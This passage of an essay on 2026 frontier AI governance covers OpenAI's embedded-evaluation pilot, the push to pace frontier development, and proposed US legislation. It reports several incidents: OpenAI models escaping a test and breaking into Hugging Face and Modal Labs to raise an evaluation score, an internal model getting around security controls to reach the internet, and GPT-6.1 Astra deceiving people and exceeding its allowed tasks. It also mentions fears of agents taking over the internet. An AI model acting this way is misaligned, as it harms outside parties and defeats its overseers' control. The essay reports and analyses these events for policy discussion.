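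Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that such evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings. In October, Korbak and two colleagues, the safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside auditors.

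On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four groups:

- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- *METR* is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
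- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.
- *Goodfire* is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

METR had also recently tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test.

#### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

By early December, OpenAI had not given outside assessors the access an employee has, although it had given them more than outsiders usually get. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could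 read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI also has some control over what the public learns. It can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

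The evaluators did win some protection. OpenAI can't demand that a finding be cut just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how any cuts limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

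OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its plan to carry out a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027 is some evidence of this. A company can also reasonably start with a pilot before opening its systems to strangers, and few of its own employees can see everything. But even a junior employee can talk freely to colleagues, and outsiders would need such conversations to find out what they had failed to ask about. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks OpenAI may be backing away from Altman's pledge. He notes that the company presented the pilot as meeting commitments under another agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge.

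The dispute sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence the decision while talks were ongoing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

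Altman's promise passed the first test, because OpenAI could grant the access without anyone's help. It largely failed the second, because he set no date and "employee-like" could mean anything from a desk in the building to a researcher's full access. It does better on the third, but only because the evaluators insisted on the right to describe the conditions of their access. Without that right, OpenAI could have announced four respected partners and let the public assume they had seen everything.

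Breaking the promise would mainly damage OpenAI's reputation, but it may also hurt the company politically. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight by pointing to outside groups such as Apollo. If those groups say they can't do the work, legislators have a stronger reason to require access. Transluce has committed to publishing which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined, and that list should be better evidence than either side's statements so far.

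## A worked case: the push in 2026 to slow frontier AI development

The demand to slow down threatens a frontier developer's business more than any other. Campaigners first made it on a large scale in 2023, and no leading company agreed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their own work, and their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

### The pause letter of March 2023

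About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to start immediately, cover all the main developers and be open to outside checks. They wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both signed.

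No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI developer, xAI, four months later. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but this was not a concession because he was describing the company's existing plans.

The cost model easily explains the refusal. Few of the signatories could withhold labour, purchases or legal permission from a developer. The companies drew some criticism for refusing, but they could have fallen behind their competitors if they had agreed.

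People also disagreed about whether a pause would have helped. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, so researchers would have had little to study. He may be right, but he also ran a company that did not want to stop.

A narrower proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, ties a joint pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, which the 2023 letter did not do. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A trigger like this gives companies a reason to stop at a particular moment, but someone still has to ensure that they all do.

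### OpenAI's break-in and its halt to training

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told law enforcement before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

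OpenAI shut down the research model and temporarily halted training. Altman said the incident had forced the halt, and he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

The incident best explains the halt. After its models attacked strangers, the company had its own reasons to stop and find out why, including the risk of lawsuits and of a worse attack. No regulator is known to have ordered it to stop, and the employees' petition came a week after the disclosure.

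OpenAI's own safety rules may have contributed. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models might have reached the "critical" level in those rules, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The disclosure is easier to attribute to outsiders, because the victim had already reported the break-in and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it.

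### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The next day it had more than 1,200. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by company from the first evening:

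| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They also understate support among senior staff. OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety signed, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Meta's chief scientist signed on the day Mark Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Hardly anyone from xAI signed.

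The statement, which had more than a thousand signatures, was closer to staff and management lobbying Washington together than to employees pressing their employers. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to write it. OpenAI's endorsement also committed the company to very little, because it expected the need to slow down to come "at some point in the future".

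The signatures may still be useful later. An executive who has signed will find it harder to argue that a law on pacing is unnecessary, and employees can remind the executive of having signed.

### Why the signatories asked the government for tools

In the earlier payoff example, a developer lost six times as much by slowing down alone as by slowing down with its rival. Employees who asked only their own company to slow down would have been asking it to take the larger loss.

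Companies cannot easily arrange a joint slowdown on their own, even though it would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone. Each needs to know whether the others are keeping the agreement, and none has the right to inspect a competitor's computers. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, pointed out that such an agreement between competitors would also raise antitrust problems. A government can order inspections, change or waive competition rules, and negotiate with China.

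The US government had already shown that it could slow releases. In the two months before the letter, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These are the clearest cases in 2026 of outside pressure holding back a frontier model. Nolan writes that the government imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency, so developers also had a commercial reason to want a more predictable system.

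The modest wording attracted people who disagreed about what should happen next. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, but Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found that the signatories disagreed. Many of them would probably not have signed a demand for an immediate slowdown.

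Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, thought the authors had conceded too much to get those names. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. But he welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected other objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American developers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories' employers "could just stop."

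The payoff example only partly answers Sinofsky. It explains why a developer would not give up the race alone, but a developer could still take other steps alone. OpenAI had just halted training on its own. A company could also have promised to join a specific agreement once named rivals had signed it, but neither endorsement included such a promise.

### A resignation and the reaction in Congress

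On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity when he left. He wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon published no internal documents, and others had left with similar warnings. But this time, people still working at Anthropic backed him up under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a new recruit who had misunderstood the company.

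Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee.

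Congressional leaders were less alarmed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House had four working days left before the election and that its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating AI as urgent. A senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Coxon's resignation did not start that effort, since Thune was already working on it in July.

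New York City moved faster. Coxon agreed to testify at a council hearing on 5 October, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council subpoenaed xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, after the company did not reply. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay.

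### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his September essay. He wrote that AI companies had to slow the rate at which their models became more capable, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with their governments' help.
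3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two depended on other people.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated worries, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

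The timing suggests that Coxon prompted the essay, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with him "on far more than I disagree with him". But on 4 June, before the break-in and the resignation, Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause. Amodei had also already complained in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. The resignation probably affected the essay's timing more than his views.

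Amodei's own reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. So the July incident was an important cause even at a company that had not experienced it.

Amodei could also have written the same essay out of self-interest. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a fair point in favour of coordination, but it also means the leading company would keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked all developers to slow down.

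Musk and Altman gave up nothing by agreeing, and their endorsements count as statements on the ladder of change. The delays that followed are better evidence of changed behavior because they affected actual models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety and one of the July signatories, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to tasks it was allowed to do.

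The test results are the most direct explanation. OpenAI also had a business reason to hold back a model like this, because customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. After the Hugging Face break-in, a second serious incident would have been much more damaging than the first.

Pressure may have made OpenAI apply its standards more strictly, but outsiders have no good way to measure this. It would help to know whether the company would have released a model with the same results a year earlier. The decision does show that safety staff could stop a launch, which many of the ethics workers in the earlier interviews could not do.

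Holding back GPT-6.1 from the public delayed a product for only a short time. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also did not have to stop training GPT-6.1's successor.

In September OpenAI had separately delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) links the delay directly to the incident. The delay was closer to what campaigners had asked for than the shelved release was.

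### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if the work needed more time.

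Amodei (2026) described other voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

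#### How much did it cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up nearly half of it.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The announcement may not explain the whole rise, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend. Still, developers who expect any delay to cause a sharp fall in their share price now have one example of a delay that didn't.

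The delay also looks smaller compared with the company's overall rate of progress. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the company would advance about 1.8 times as fast as it had the year before. Progress won't stop completely, because the delay applies to one stage of one model.

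#### Why did Anthropic do it?

Anthropic was under plenty of pressure. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several well-known safety researchers had also broken with the company.

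The protest is unlikely to have caused the delay by itself. Pretraining had been due to start that month, so Anthropic may well have decided to postpone it before the protest. Losing the confidence of safety researchers is a more plausible cause, because the company recruits from that community and depends on its reputation there. Amodei writes that candidates often choose Anthropic because of its safety practices.

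Anthropic had other reasons for the delay. Theft of the new model would destroy much of its commercial value, and better security reduces that risk. Amodei was also asking Congress for strict rules, which is easier for a company that has already accepted some of them. No published document shows how executives weighed these reasons, so the safest conclusion is that pressure made the delay more attractive to a company whose leaders already favoured it.

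#### Will it last?

The 14-day wait passes two of the four tests for a promise. Anthropic can carry it out alone, and has said what it will do and for how long. But the company decides which models advance the frontier, and outsiders can't see how it uses those models unless its evaluators report on that use. Anthropic can also drop the wait at any time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

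The pause in releases has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic can use an unreleased model for its own research after 14 days. If a developer withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one, the public loses access while development continues.

### The plans for a law

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed companies would examine the models and could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside each developer.

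The two remaining parts concern speed directly. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could also stop a model that passed a set level of capability until its safety measures caught up. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither company's leaders called for development to stop, and Amodei described a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

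By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- *The FRONTIER Act*, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it released an advanced model.
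- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly addresses the pace of development, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in the middle of 2028. Amodei feared that a group of AI agents could take over the internet much sooner than that, within 6 to 12 months.

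Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He is not entirely hostile to the push, though. His administration has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

### The critics

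David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the same charge against Anthropic the year before. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside the company.

The details fit poorly with the charge that Anthropic is writing rules for its own comfort. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect developers from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own comfort would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The waiting period would also have forced Anthropic to change how it used each of its best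 models over the past year, which SB 53 would not have done.

Sacks's suspicion is more reasonable about the overall effect. If the leading developers all slow down equally, they stay in front, and a company trying to catch up may reach the regulated level just as the rules become expensive. Congress could reduce this problem by letting an independent agency, rather than the leading developers, set the thresholds.

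Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, attacked Amodei on different grounds. In a letter on 5 October, he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and wanted him to talk more about how AI could defend the country.

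Moreno found a real tension, but Anthropic could not have resolved it by staying silent. A company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's prospectus did warn of existential ones. Moreno's letter also gives no reason to think the warnings are false, and if Amodei believes them, investors are better off hearing them.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same share offering. He observes that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He does not think an industry can restrain itself when restraint conflicts with its interests. He also objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can rely on the government's power to punish.

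Sceptics have gained more evidence since September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing, and a company that expected a long slowdown would presumably want to buy less.

Some of this evidence reflects earlier decisions, because developers plan models and sign computing contracts well before the models are released. A slowdown that began in the autumn would mostly appear in 2027. Amodei also warned in September that progress would "still seem fast". That may be true, but it means a steady stream of new models can't prove him wrong. The start dates of large training runs would be a better measure if companies published them.

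### What has changed and what is still a proposal

| Change in practice in 2026 | Who decided it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt to training after the July break-in | OpenAI | It has ended |
| Delay to training the most powerful models in September | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | OpenAI, which has released a later model |
| Next pretraining run moved from November to January or later | Anthropic | Anthropic |
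| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| More than 100 staff moving to safety and security | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | US government | Officials restored access to the two Anthropic models |
| Incident hotline with China | US and Chinese governments | Either government |

Most of these changes are practices, the third rung of the ladder, and the companies that made them can end them without anyone else's approval. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable delay in training, although Hassabis and Musk backed the September call.

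The following are still only proposals:

- the international tools that the July signatories asked for
- the 60 to 90-day wait and the limits on capability in Amodei's plan
- Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence
- all three federal bills, along with the kill switch and the ban on superintelligence that other members of Congress want

Anthropic's January date will provide an early check. If the company starts training then, it should be able to say what it improved during the delay and who outside the company confirmed the improvements.
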